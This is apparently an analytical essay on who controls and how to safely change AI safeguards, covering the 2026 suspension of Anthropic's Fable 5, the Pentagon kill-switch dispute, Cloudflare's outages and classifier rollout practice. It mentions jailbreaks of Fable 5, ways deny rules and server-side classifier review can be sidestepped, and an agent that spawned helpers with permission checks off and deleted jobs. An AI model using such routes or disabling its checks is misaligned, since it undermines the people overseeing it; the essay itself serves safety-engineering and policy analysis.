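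Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick addressed the US government's original suspension order to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Two weeks later, Lutnick wrote to Tom Brown, the company's chief compute officer, to partly lift it, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. The letters show whom the government dealt with, but not who disabled the models or who could have objected.

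Users have good reason to want to know which roles can order or approve a change, though they don't need names. If one engineer on call can turn off auto mode, Anthropic can respond quickly, but a mistake or a stolen login could interrupt everyone's work. If an executive has to approve the change, the response is slower, and the executive may also be responsible for sales, which could influence the decision.

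### What administrators can and can't refuse

An organisation's administrator can use managed settings to forbid auto mode, even in sessions already using it. They can also write deny rules, which block matching commands even for users who have turned off all other checks.

These rules always apply to commands whose wording they match, but a command worded differently can have the same effect. When a feature called Code Mode is on, Claude can run shell commands in forms the rules don't match. Anthropic also exempts the tool Claude uses to end a conversation, as long as Claude has at least one other tool.

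Auto mode runs only if Anthropic, the administrator and the user all allow it, so any of them can stop it. Administrators can make it the default for every member, but this has no effect if Anthropic has turned it off.

This arrangement is good at preventing unwanted autonomy but doesn't protect against unwanted interruptions. A company that relies on an agent to process orders overnight may worry more about interruptions. Such a company needs a backup that doesn't depend on auto mode, such as narrow rules that approve the job's usual commands in advance.

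Customers can refuse some changes to the classifier itself. An environment variable makes Claude Code send its own classifier requests instead of asking Anthropic's server to review actions. Since version 2.1.302, another variable selects the exact model that handles those requests. A customer who sets both would probably avoid a stricter rule or new model that Anthropic introduces only in its server review, but would also miss urgent fixes made there. Anthropic could still turn off auto mode or retire the chosen model.

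Cloud companies can also turn access to a model on or off on their own platforms. When Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own products on 1 July, customers of Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's platforms had to wait for access there to be restored separately. A government agency that hosts models can also cut off access. In February, the US General Services Administration suspended all Anthropic models on its USAi service without Anthropic's help.

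### The order of 12 June 2026

The suspension of Fable 5 is the clearest case of the state ordering a change, a developer carrying it out and users being unable to refuse. Anthropic had released two versions of the same model on 9 June. Fable 5 was for the public, while Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, went to a small group of organisations to use for defensive cybersecurity. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 beforehand and approved its release.

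*The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's researchers got past Fable 5's safeguards and that Amazon told Anthropic. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, which he did that day. Jassy also said he was worried about the hacking abilities of all the leading models, including those from other companies. Amazon was Anthropic's cloud partner and one of its largest investors, having put in at least $13 billion.

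At least five other companies also contacted senior officials, according to The Decoder's *Amazon and five other companies reportedly triggered the government crackdown*. On 12 June, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily, but Anthropic refused. Lutnick's letter reached the company at 5:21 p.m., Washington time.

The letter required Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model. It threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to Bloomberg's account in News Times, *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Anthropic took both models offline by 10 p.m. The Decoder reports that the order allowed only 90 minutes. If so, Anthropic may have missed the deadline by up to three hours. Herrera and Nolan instead place the 90-minute deadline before the letter.

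Anthropic could refuse the voluntary request without breaking any law. Once Lutnick had signed the letter, Anthropic's remaining options were to apply for a licence, challenge the order or comply. It complied but objected publicly.

### The government's reasons

The letter said officials feared that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). This concern is more serious than the few software flaws that Amazon's researchers had found. Fable 5's safeguards were the main barrier between the public and abilities that Anthropic itself considered too dangerous to release. If one method could bypass them, officials had reason to fear that another might unlock much more.

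Officials also doubted Anthropic's judgement. Anthropic had given the government a list of 111 organisations that would receive an earlier Mythos model, then added about 50 more. Herrera and Nolan, citing the Washington Post, report that one was a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of links to China, and that the National Security Agency had wanted emergency export controls even before Fable 5 launched. A source close to Anthropic told them that Anthropic had quickly cut off a telecoms company when the government asked. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) also lists suspected unauthorised Chinese access among the reported motives.

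In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks. S&P Global (2026) reports that Kessler said such assessments come from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department. Anthropic says the center later praised Fable 5's safeguards. The government hasn't published an assessment showing whether the center was more worried on 12 June.

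### Anthropic's objections

Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a jailbreak. Anthropic believed the jailbreak amounted to asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix the flaws in it. The company argued that if a narrow jailbreak were enough to recall a model, no leading developer could release a new model.

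More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the government to lift the restrictions. Katie Moussouris, a security expert who reviewed Amazon's report at Anthropic's request, called the response wildly disproportionate. These specialists probably understood the technique better than most officials, but they had no access to whatever intelligence the government held about foreign users.

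The legal basis was also disputed. Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, a private notice telling one company that it needs an export licence. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) explains that the department regularly sends such letters about chips bound for China but had never sent one this broad. Export-control experts told Reuters that people use AI models remotely, and that the regulations don't cover remote use. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal institute LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was "on very shaky legal ground". No court tested its legality before the government lifted the order.

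### How an order about foreigners reached everyone

US export law treats giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the country as an export. The order also covered a German student in Boston and Anthropic's own foreign staff, so blocking foreign internet addresses wouldn't have been enough. Anthropic couldn't check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models even for Americans, whom the order allowed to keep using them.

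The suspension lasted almost 19 days for Fable 5's users. Some Mythos 5 users regained access sooner because the government could name them. On 26 June Lutnick dropped the licence requirement for organisations on a list attached to the letter. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that officials had evaluated the risk of the model being diverted and judged the safeguards adequate. Officials lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a stricter classifier.

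A more precise switch would have let many people keep using Fable 5. If Anthropic had already verified the nationality of some business customers' staff, it might have kept the model running for them. Before the order arrived, it could also have offered to send every cybersecurity request to Opus 4.8, as it already did with nearly all biology questions. This would have been crude, but writers and accountants would have kept access. It's unclear whether Anthropic made such an offer or whether officials would have accepted it.

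A control that can cut off selected groups of users also carries risks. To sort users by nationality, Anthropic would have to collect identity documents even from people who only want help with a spreadsheet. Such a control would also make an order easier to issue. Cutting off everyone drew objections from cybersecurity executives, members of Congress and allied governments within days, and an order that quietly removed a small group of foreigners would probably have met much less resistance. Developers should be able to separate high-risk uses from ordinary ones, but it's much less clear that they should build a switch for each nationality.

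Anthropic had built a way to withdraw a model, intending it for its own purposes, including safety. The government used it to carry out a decision that Anthropic thought was wrong. Any global control can be used this way, because an official who can compel the developer to operate it doesn't need a separate one.

The suspension also led Anthropic to promise to give government partners more early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, and to share information about serious jailbreaks quickly. President Trump's executive order of 2 June had set up a voluntary scheme for showing new models to the government before release. The scheme is voluntary only in a weak sense, because Kessler told the House committee that developers who stay out of it now know the government has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

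### The Pentagon's fear of a remote switch

The US Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, blacklisted Anthropic partly because the company might switch off a model. Three months later, the government made Anthropic switch one off. The dispute with the department began over a contract. The department wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic insisted on two exceptions, lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

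On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree to supply Claude without the restrictions. If it didn't, he warned, the department would either label it a supply-chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act, which could force it to comply. Anthropic refused. President Trump then told all federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced the supply-chain label.

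Emil Michael, a senior Defense Department official, made the written case against Anthropic afterwards, in a four-page memo dated 2 March. He wrote that Anthropic could "attempt to disable" its model or change the model's behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations". He also feared hidden biases and backdoors. He cited an incident in which an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation. Amodei had already told the department that Anthropic did not object to that use.

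Anthropic replied that it couldn't do what Michael feared. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the evidence, which the government did not dispute. Once Anthropic has supplied a model to the department or its contractor, it can't access, alter or shut down the model, or see what the department asks it. The government version records a risk score for each request, but Anthropic can't read the scores and the system can't intervene.

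In these deployments, Anthropic's two exceptions were therefore contract terms that Anthropic had no technical way to enforce. Michael said that Anthropic had offered to consider exceptions if the department called it in real time, which would be a serious problem in the middle of an operation. But if the department had ignored the contract and not called, Claude would have kept running unless the model itself refused the task.

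### Where the model runs

| Where the model runs | Can the developer switch it off remotely? | How an urgent fix arrives |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's own servers | Yes | With the next request |
| A commercial cloud platform | Often, but the cloud company also controls access | When the fix reaches that platform |
| An isolated government system | No, if the developer has no access | As a new model, after fresh testing |

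Whether a remote switch exists depends on who runs the servers and whether the system running the model accepts outside instructions. A contract can forbid a developer to use a switch, but isolating the model can remove it.

In 2025, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its requests. Anthropic worked with its partners to fix the problem. Agencies that use the commercial version are subject to Anthropic's classifiers, while the special government version has no classifiers that can block a request.

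Isolation also prevents Anthropic from applying emergency fixes itself. If it discovered a serious flaw in a model on an isolated network, it could only warn the department and supply a replacement. The cloud company and the department would then test the new model before using it. This is slow, but the tests happen before the change, whereas users of Anthropic's own servers may discover a change in the middle of a task.

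The developer keeps some influence even over an isolated customer. Anthropic can train its model to refuse certain tasks, and a copy on a sealed network will keep refusing them. Testing should reveal frequent refusals but could miss rare ones. An isolated customer also still needs a developer to supply better models as the technology improves.

### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic challenged the blacklisting in two courts because the department had acted under two laws. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled for Anthropic on the older law, which covers the risk that an adversary sabotages or subverts a system. Lin found that the government had backed away from its claim of backdoor access and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. She treated the blacklisting as unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism. She also struck down Trump's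 government-wide ban and Hegseth's order that military contractors stop doing any business with Anthropic.

The appeals court in Washington, D.C., reached the opposite result on 25 September, ruling 2–1 under a broader law from 2018. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that Anthropic told the court it had no backdoor or remote killswitch. The majority answered that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and that the department can't keep using systems "trapped in amber". It held that the law covers manipulation of a product even when the motive is good.

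This argument shifts the dispute from a kill switch to how the model is trained. Judge Gregory Katsas, who wrote the majority opinion, had already made it at the hearing in May. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) quotes him telling the lawyers to "forget about the concern about the kill switch in real time" because the model was still unpredictable. According to Reuters' *Appeals court declines to block Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), he also warned in the opinion of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing military operations to fail.

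The majority is right that a customer who needs new versions of a model depends on whoever trains them. But every AI developer shapes its models through training, so that dependence alone can't explain why one developer is a risk and its competitors aren't. The remaining difference is that Anthropic insisted on two contractual limits. A department that finds those limits unacceptable has a good reason to buy from someone else, which is a milder step than declaring Anthropic a national security risk.

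Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, thought the law required intentionally subversive and deceptive acts. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. The industry association CCIA also called the precedent troubling in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026).

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case. Until a court rules otherwise, only the label under the 2018 law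 stands, not the one under the older law.

### Who should have the last word

In March the government treated Anthropic's supposed ability to disable a model as a threat, and in June it threatened penalties unless Anthropic restricted two models. These positions look contradictory, but they are consistent if the government believes that it, rather than the company, should decide when a model stops. Hegseth told Anthropic in February that other suppliers "would never hold any veto power over" the department.

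The argument for giving developers the final say is based on their knowledge. In emails to the Pentagon, Amodei defended Anthropic's limits by saying they came from its understanding of how its models behave and fail. A developer can also see an attack across many customers and respond within minutes. But developers also have commercial interests, and outsiders often can't check their technical claims in time. Anthropic may well have been right about the jailbreak when it refused to withdraw Fable 5 on 12 June, but officials had only a few hours to evaluate its argument.

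Customers have a strong claim over their own systems, because they own the data and have to live with the result. An elected government can also argue that voters can hold it to account for how it fights a war, while nobody elected Anthropic. But people whom an autonomous weapon kills by mistake or a surveillance system watches aren't parties to the contract.

Anthropic's lawyer Kelly Dunbar argued that a government that doesn't trust Claude could choose not to buy it. This is a fair answer for most disputes between a developer and a customer, since either can end the deal and neither can command the other. It doesn't resolve disputes over what a model might do to people outside the deal, who can't avoid the consequences by refusing to buy it.

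Public authorities are better placed to represent those strangers, and Anthropic agrees that the government should be able to block unsafe releases. It wants a law with a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Kessler resisted calls for more rules, saying more regulation doesn't necessarily mean more national security. Detailed rules could go out of date within months, but after a private letter, every other developer has to guess what would prompt another.

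*Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), a letter from two Democrats and two Republicans in Congress, shows how much information was missing in June. They asked Lutnick for the evidence behind the order, whether publicly available models had the same abilities, what would persuade the department to lift the order, and who would decide. A reasonable law would require officials to answer such questions when they issue an order, at least to a court or a committee if the answers are secret.

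Even a good American law would give no say to people abroad who can't vote in the United States. The June order cut off such people in Europe, Asia and elsewhere, including security teams at allied organisations that were using Mythos 5 to protect their own systems. They can reduce the risk of being cut off by keeping a second supplier, preferably in another country.

Who should control a classifier depends on whom it protects. The customer should make the final decision about an action classifier, except where an agent could damage other people's systems. The developer should be able to tighten a misuse classifier immediately, and a public authority should be able to overrule the developer under a published law.

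A law that lets officials stop a dangerous model shouldn't also let them order its safeguards removed. Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply a model without limits that the company considered necessary. A government that wrongly orders a model offline can allow it back, as happened with Fable 5 after three weeks, but it may not be able to undo what people did with a model whose safeguards it had ordered the developer to remove.

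## Testing, ending and reviewing an emergency change

Engineers have to choose how fast to release an emergency change. The usual precaution in software is a staged release, in which a small share of users get the change first and the rest get it only if nothing breaks. This limits how many people a faulty change affects, but during an attack it leaves everyone still waiting for the change unprotected.

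A simple model shows when the wait is worth it. Let q be the chance that the change is faulty, D the hourly cost if a faulty change reached everyone, and A the hourly harm from the attack if nobody had the change. For every hour that the later users wait, they suffer their share of A and avoid, on average, their share of qD. Staging therefore pays if

qD > A

If engineers see a one-in-twenty chance that a new rule will block ordinary work and waste 10,000 hours of users' time every hour, the expected loss is 500 hours of work an hour. They should release the rule in stages unless the attack destroys more than that. The size of the first group doesn't affect this threshold, but it does affect how soon anyone notices a fault. The case for staging is stronger if a faulty change would also fail to stop the attack.

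The hard part is estimating q, because a change that looks harmless tempts engineers to treat it as zero.

### Cloudflare's outage of 5 December 2025

Cloudflare filters traffic between websites and their visitors to block attacks. Cloudflare (2025) published an account of its December outage on the day it happened. The trouble began when a critical flaw in React, a popular toolkit for building websites, created an emergency. Cloudflare's firewall holds part of each incoming request in memory while checking it. To protect more customers from the flaw, the company began gradually rolling out an increase in the amount it could hold, from 128 kilobytes to 1 megabyte.

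During the rollout, engineers noticed that an internal testing tool couldn't handle the larger size. Customers' traffic didn't depend on the tool, so the engineers turned it off with a killswitch. They sent the change through Cloudflare's global configuration system, which reaches every server within seconds and can't roll changes out gradually.

Cloudflare's killswitch correctly made the servers skip the rule that ran the tests. But code that ran later in the company's older proxy software still tried to read the rule's results, which did not exist, and failed. The bug had been in the code for years. Cloudflare had used the killswitch a number of times before and followed its written procedure this time too, but it had never applied the killswitch to a rule of this type.

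The instruction went out at 08:47 UTC and had reached the whole network by 08:48. Automated alerts led staff to declare an incident at 08:50. They reversed the change at 09:11, and traffic was back to normal at 09:12. For about 25 minutes, the affected customers' websites returned errors. Those customers accounted for about 28% of the web traffic Cloudflare handles.

The urgent change went through the gradual rollout system, but the trivial change, which turned off a testing tool, went everywhere at once. The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* calls the second change "seemingly innocent – but global". In the model, A was close to zero because leaving the testing tool on for another day would have done no harm, so even a tiny chance of a fault was reason enough to stage the change.

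The security company CrowdStrike had made a similar mistake on a larger scale. On 19 July 2024, it sent faulty detection data to its software on Windows computers around the world, and Microsoft estimated that about 8.5 million of them crashed. CrowdStrike withdrew the data after 78 minutes, but many of the crashed computers couldn't start up to receive the correction, so people had to repair them by hand. An AI developer can always reverse a classifier change on its own server, but a server change won't help if an update has stopped the installed program from starting.

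### What Cloudflare changed

Cloudflare's previous global outage, on 18 November 2025, lasted about two hours and ten minutes, by Cloudflare's count. The company then started work on safer releases but hadn't finished by December. In 2026 it reported that the work was complete. Most configuration changes now go out in steps, while software monitors for errors and reverses a change that causes them. Staging doesn't have to be slow, since one Cloudflare system went through more than 50 staged deployments in one week.

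Cloudflare's servers now keep using the last working configuration if they can't read a new one, which Cloudflare calls "fail stale". This would suit an action classifier. Claude Code denies an action when it gets no verdict from its classifier, but if the cause is a corrupt new rule file, using the last working rules is better than denying every action.

Cloudflare also built backup access for 18 key services, because it protects its systems with its own products and an outage can disable the tools engineers need to end it. More than 200 staff practised using the backup access in April 2026. AI companies may have the same problem. Anthropic's engineers use auto mode, so a new rule that wrongly blocked production deployments could slow down the engineers trying to withdraw it.

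### Finding faults that don't cause errors

Cloudflare's alarms went off within three minutes because its servers were returning error codes. A classifier that misjudges an action still returns a verdict in the right format and at the normal speed, so this kind of monitoring would not detect the mistake.

Cloudflare's November outage started with a new data file for a machine-learning classifier that detects bots. The company noticed the problem because servers failed when they tried to load the file. If the file had loaded properly but made the classifier worse at recognising bots, no server would have crashed, and the company might have taken much longer to find out.

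A count of blocks can substitute for an error count, but it requires a fairly large sample. At auto mode's March false positive rate of 0.4%, 1,000 harmless actions produce about 4 wrong blocks. If a new version doubles the rate, they produce about 8, but the old version would also produce 8 or more in about one sample out of twenty. With 10,000 actions, the expected counts are 40 and 80, and chance is no longer a plausible explanation for the difference. A service that reviews 100 actions a second collects 10,000 in under two minutes.

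Working out which blocks are wrong takes longer. The number of blocks should rise during an attack because the classifier is stopping it, so an increase could come from correct blocks or wrong ones. To tell them apart, the developer needs people or a stronger model to check a sample. It can also watch for indirect signs of wrong blocks, such as users manually approving a command that the classifier has just blocked.

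Misses are even harder to measure, because no one is notified when a classifier lets a dangerous action through. If one action in 10,000 is dangerous, a random sample of 10,000 will contain only about one dangerous action on which to test the classifier.

### Replaying old traffic and shadowing new traffic

A developer can measure misses by running the new classifier on recorded actions whose correct verdict is already known, including past attacks. Anthropic could use the datasets behind its March error rates, but they include only 52 real overeager actions, so a single changed verdict would move the miss rate on those by about two percentage points. It would also have to run each test several times, because the classifier's verdict on the same action can change between runs.

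A replay can show that the new classifier would have blocked the fourth command in a session, but not what the agent would have done next. The agent might have found a safe alternative immediately or wasted an hour.

Replays also need stored data. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a blogger's reading of the company's latest safety disclosures, says Anthropic is moving towards keeping data from its most capable models for 30 days, including for customers who had asked it to keep nothing. The stated purpose is to detect attacks spread over many requests. If Anthropic also used the data to test classifiers, those customers would have another reason to object.

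In a shadow deployment, the new classifier runs on live traffic alongside the old one, but its outputs don't affect users. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a shadow deployment of a misuse classifier system from Anthropic, which flagged 0.05% of production traffic. Sharma and colleagues reported 0.38% for an earlier system in 2025. The two tests used different traffic, so the comparison is rough, but a gap this wide is probably real.

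A low flag rate can also mean that a classifier is missing more of what it should catch. The researchers therefore had people attack the new system for more than 1,700 hours, and nobody found a universal jailbreak that worked consistently. In an emergency, a developer has time for the shadow test but not for these attacks. Within an hour, the developer can learn roughly how many more requests a stricter classifier will block, but not how well it will withstand attackers who adapt to it.

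Anthropic published no such estimate when it tightened Fable 5's classifier in July. The model was offline, so Anthropic had no live Fable traffic for a shadow test. If it had kept requests from the model's first three days, it could presumably have run the tightened classifier on them and told users what to expect.

### Who gets the change first

Cloudflare sends some changes to customers on its free plan first. That limits the commercial damage from a fault, but it isn't a good way to test a classifier if free users do different work from everyone else. A random sample of sessions gives a more reliable estimate of the change's effects. If the attack mainly harms one kind of session, such as unattended runs, the developer may have to apply the change there first and accept a less reliable estimate.

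Partial release works much better for action classifiers than for misuse classifiers. If 90% of sessions have a stricter action classifier, roughly 90% of the agents that visit a web page with planted instructions are protected. But people trying to misuse a model can open several accounts. If 90% of accounts have the new misuse classifier, a person with ten accounts has a 65% chance that at least one still has the old classifier. Until the release is nearly complete, the new classifier hardly slows down a determined attacker. A developer should therefore test a new misuse classifier in shadow mode and then switch it on for everyone at once.

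### Rollback and expiry

Automatic rollback works well for routine updates. If OpenAI's server had controlled the faulty Codex prompt in July, a jump in denials could have triggered a rollback in hours instead of four days.

Automatic rollback can be risky in an emergency because tightening a classifier is bound to increase the number of blocks, and attackers who knew that too many blocks would restore the old classifier could send a flood of requests to trigger a rollback. If an emergency tightening causes too many blocks, the software should instead stop the release from spreading further and call an engineer, who can decide whether to undo it.

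The developer also needs to decide in advance what to go back to when the emergency change ends. The old classifier still has the weakness that caused the emergency, so a narrower rule may be safer. If neither is good enough, the developer can replace an action classifier with manual prompts.

An expiry date ends a measure unless someone renews it. Without one, a stricter rule stays until someone finds the time to argue for removing it, and the users who would gain most from its removal have no part in that discussion. When Anthropic brought back Fable 5 in July, it promised to keep refining the classifier but set no date for a review. It loosened the classifier about nine weeks later. With a 14-day limit, someone would have had to justify the stricter setting four times in that period, each time with newer figures on requests blocked by mistake.

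A safeguard that expires automatically can leave users exposed if the person who should renew it is away. That risk is tolerable for an action classifier that mainly protects the user, so an unrenewed rule there should lapse. A rule in a misuse classifier should stay in force past its expiry date, but the decision on whether to keep it should pass automatically to someone more senior.

The case for expiry is strongest for exemptions, the settings that turn a safeguard off for a test or a particular group. If an exemption expires too early, someone complains within the day, but if it never expires, nobody may notice.

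### Second approvers and logs

Requiring a second approver makes it harder for one careless, malicious or hacked employee to change everyone's safeguards. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic requires two people to approve access to its model weights, the files that make up a model. Anthropic hasn't said whether the same rule applies to classifiers.

A second approver probably wouldn't have prevented Cloudflare's outage, because the engineers were following the procedure and the change looked safe. It would have been more useful to ask whether anyone had ever used the killswitch on this kind of rule. A reviewer with a short list of such questions is more useful than one who only confirms that the first engineer intended to make the change.

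The second approver should also be a person. thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, infers that humans no longer do most of Anthropic's internal code reviews, which now rely on Claude Opus 4.8. That may be fine for ordinary code, but a model shouldn't be the only check on a change to the classifiers that restrain it and its successors.

A log of changes should record who ordered each one, who approved it, the reason, the previous version and the expiry date. The log is tamper-evident if altering an old entry leaves a trace. One method adds to each entry a short code computed from the entry before it, so editing an old entry makes the later codes wrong. If the company regularly gives the latest code to an outside auditor, it can't rewrite the whole log without the auditor being able to tell.

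An accident at Anthropic shows how a missing record can hinder a review. An employee whose AI use the company didn't log gave an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive computing cluster. Because of some outdated instructions, the agent started helpers with permission checks turned off, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. The deletions alerted staff to the problem. ai.rud.is reports that Anthropic believes the agent was trying to delete only its own jobs, but the company can't confirm this without a record.

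### Eleven months without biology classifiers

Anyone who opened an affected website could see Cloudflare's mistake. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed a much less visible failure in its *Risk Report* (2026), a periodic assessment of catastrophic risks. Anthropic pays outside contractors to converse with its models and rate the answers, which it uses for training. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* that the classifiers against biological weapons did not run on any of this traffic from May 2025 to April 2026. About 50,000 people had access, and they generated around 133 million exchanges.

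The cause was a flag intended only for internal use. It turned off both the blocking and the logging of requests that the classifiers would have flagged, so Anthropic's reviewers had nothing to review. Outside vendors vetted the contractors, and Anthropic now thinks that before April 2026 a person seeking to build a weapon could probably have got a job with one of those vendors.

Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 check everything people typed on these platforms during the gap. The model marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of those, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 came from red-teaming, in which people ask for dangerous material to test a model. The company examined the remaining 62 and found no worrying misuse.

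This is fairly reassuring, though the review relied on another classifier, which may have missed things. Anthropic also argues that real help with a biological weapon would take repeated conversations over weeks. thezvi disagrees, because someone stuck on a single step might need only one good answer.

Anthropic published its previous risk report in February, while the classifiers were off. The report did not assess the contractor platforms, according to *Anthropic's AI Risk Report* (2026), a post on the blog yage.ai. Anthropic has since raised its February rating for the risk from known types of biological and chemical weapons from "very low" to "low". A periodic safety review is of limited use if it covers only the systems where staff already expect the safeguards to matter.

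According to the same post, the systems built to detect problems were almost never the first to detect the failures Anthropic disclosed. In another of the post's examples, a misconfigured filter let unwanted transcripts into the training data for several generations of models. Staff discovered the error while investigating odd behaviour in a new model.

The post recommends regularly sending a request that the classifier should block and raising an alarm if it gets through. A daily probe on the contractor platforms would have revealed the gap on the first day. The probe has to take the same route as real traffic, because one sent through Anthropic's public API would have shown the classifiers working. The post also says that the switch for a safeguard should never control its log.

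Counting the flags could have worked too. If the later review is a fair guide, a working classifier would have flagged three or four transcripts a day on these platforms, many of them from people whose job was to trigger it, so a week without any flags should have looked suspicious.

Emergency changes make such checks more important because engineers working quickly add exemptions for testers, partners and broken workflows. Each exemption can outlast the emergency without causing an error message.

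### What the law requires afterwards

California's Senate Bill 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has applied since 1 January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They have to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. The act lists four kinds of incident:

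- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their theft or modification, that results in death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which the act defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage in a single incident
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk

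The European Union's AI Act sets a lower threshold of harm. Article 55 requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents, and possible corrective measures, to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay". A serious incident is one that directly or indirectly leads to a death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. These duties began on 2 August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to fine providers a year later.

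A voluntary code of practice adds reporting deadlines for companies that sign it, including Anthropic and OpenAI. The first report is due within 2 days for disrupted infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm. Companies then send updates at least every 4 weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

Neither law requires a developer to report a tightening in itself. Under the European rules, the developer would include it as a corrective measure in its report on the incident that prompted it, if that incident was serious enough to report.

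| Event | California | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| A precautionary tightening that hurts nobody | No report | No report |
| An attack using a jailbroken model cripples a power grid | Only if people die or the damage is catastrophic, depending on the cause | Report within 2 days |
| A wrong block delays a hospital's response to an intrusion, and a patient dies | Probably no report | Possibly a report within 10 days |
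| A classifier is off for months, with no known harm | No report | Not a serious incident, but the developer may have to update its risk assessment of the model |

The hospital example follows from the word "indirectly", and no regulator or court is known to have applied that word to a blocked request. If one did, developers would have a legal reason to measure how their false positives affect people. At present, they have much more legal reason to worry about false negatives.

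Apart from California's rule on models that deceive their developers, these duties generally apply only after harm has occurred, so the two laws require little disclosure of near misses. thezvi credits Anthropic with disclosing a good deal in the August report that it did not have to. A less forthcoming company could have fixed the same gap without disclosing it.

### An illustration, from alarm to public report

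The following example is an invented emergency involving an action classifier in a coding agent. The last column gives the nearest practice that any company is known to follow.

| When | Step | Known practice |
|---|---|---|
| Monday, 14:00 | A researcher reports that a disguised installation command gets past the classifier and sends out the user's passwords. The team on call repeats the attack on a test machine. | Anthropic said in June that it was creating a round-the-clock team for jailbreak reports. |
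| 14:20 | The team drafts a rule against this type of command, sets it to lapse in seven days, and logs the reason and the previous version. | None known for classifiers |
| 14:30 | The team replays recorded attacks and 10,000 harmless actions, then runs the rule in shadow on live traffic. | Anthropic has used shadow deployment for a misuse classifier. |
| 14:45 | An engineer from another team approves the change. | Anthropic does this for access to model weights. |
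| 14:50 | One session in ten gets the rule. Users start approving a third of the blocked commands by hand, nearly all from one popular installer, so the software halts the release. | Cloudflare releases most configuration changes in steps, with automatic rollback. |
| 15:05 | The team exempts the genuine installer, repeats the tests and gets the exemption approved. | None known for classifiers |
| 15:20 | Every session gets the corrected rule. Blocks carry a reason code, and the public changelog gains an entry. | Anthropic shows reasons for Fable 5's API refusals, and Cloudflare keeps a global changelog. |
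| 15:30, then daily | A harmless imitation of the attack goes through every route, including cloud platforms, unattended runs and contractors' accounts. | None known |
| Tuesday | Lawyers check whether the attack has caused reportable harm. The company warns the government and offers it the new rule for testing. | Anthropic has promised the US government both for significant jailbreaks. |
| The next Monday | The rule lapses unless a named manager renews it, using a new count of wrong blocks. | None known |
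| Two weeks later | The company publishes the times, the number of sessions affected, both error rates and its own mistakes. | Cloudflare published its account on the day of its outage. |

Halting the release left nine in ten sessions exposed for another half hour. But sending the first version to everyone at 14:50 would have blocked ordinary installations. Some users would then have turned off all checks to finish their work, exposing their passwords to the attack.
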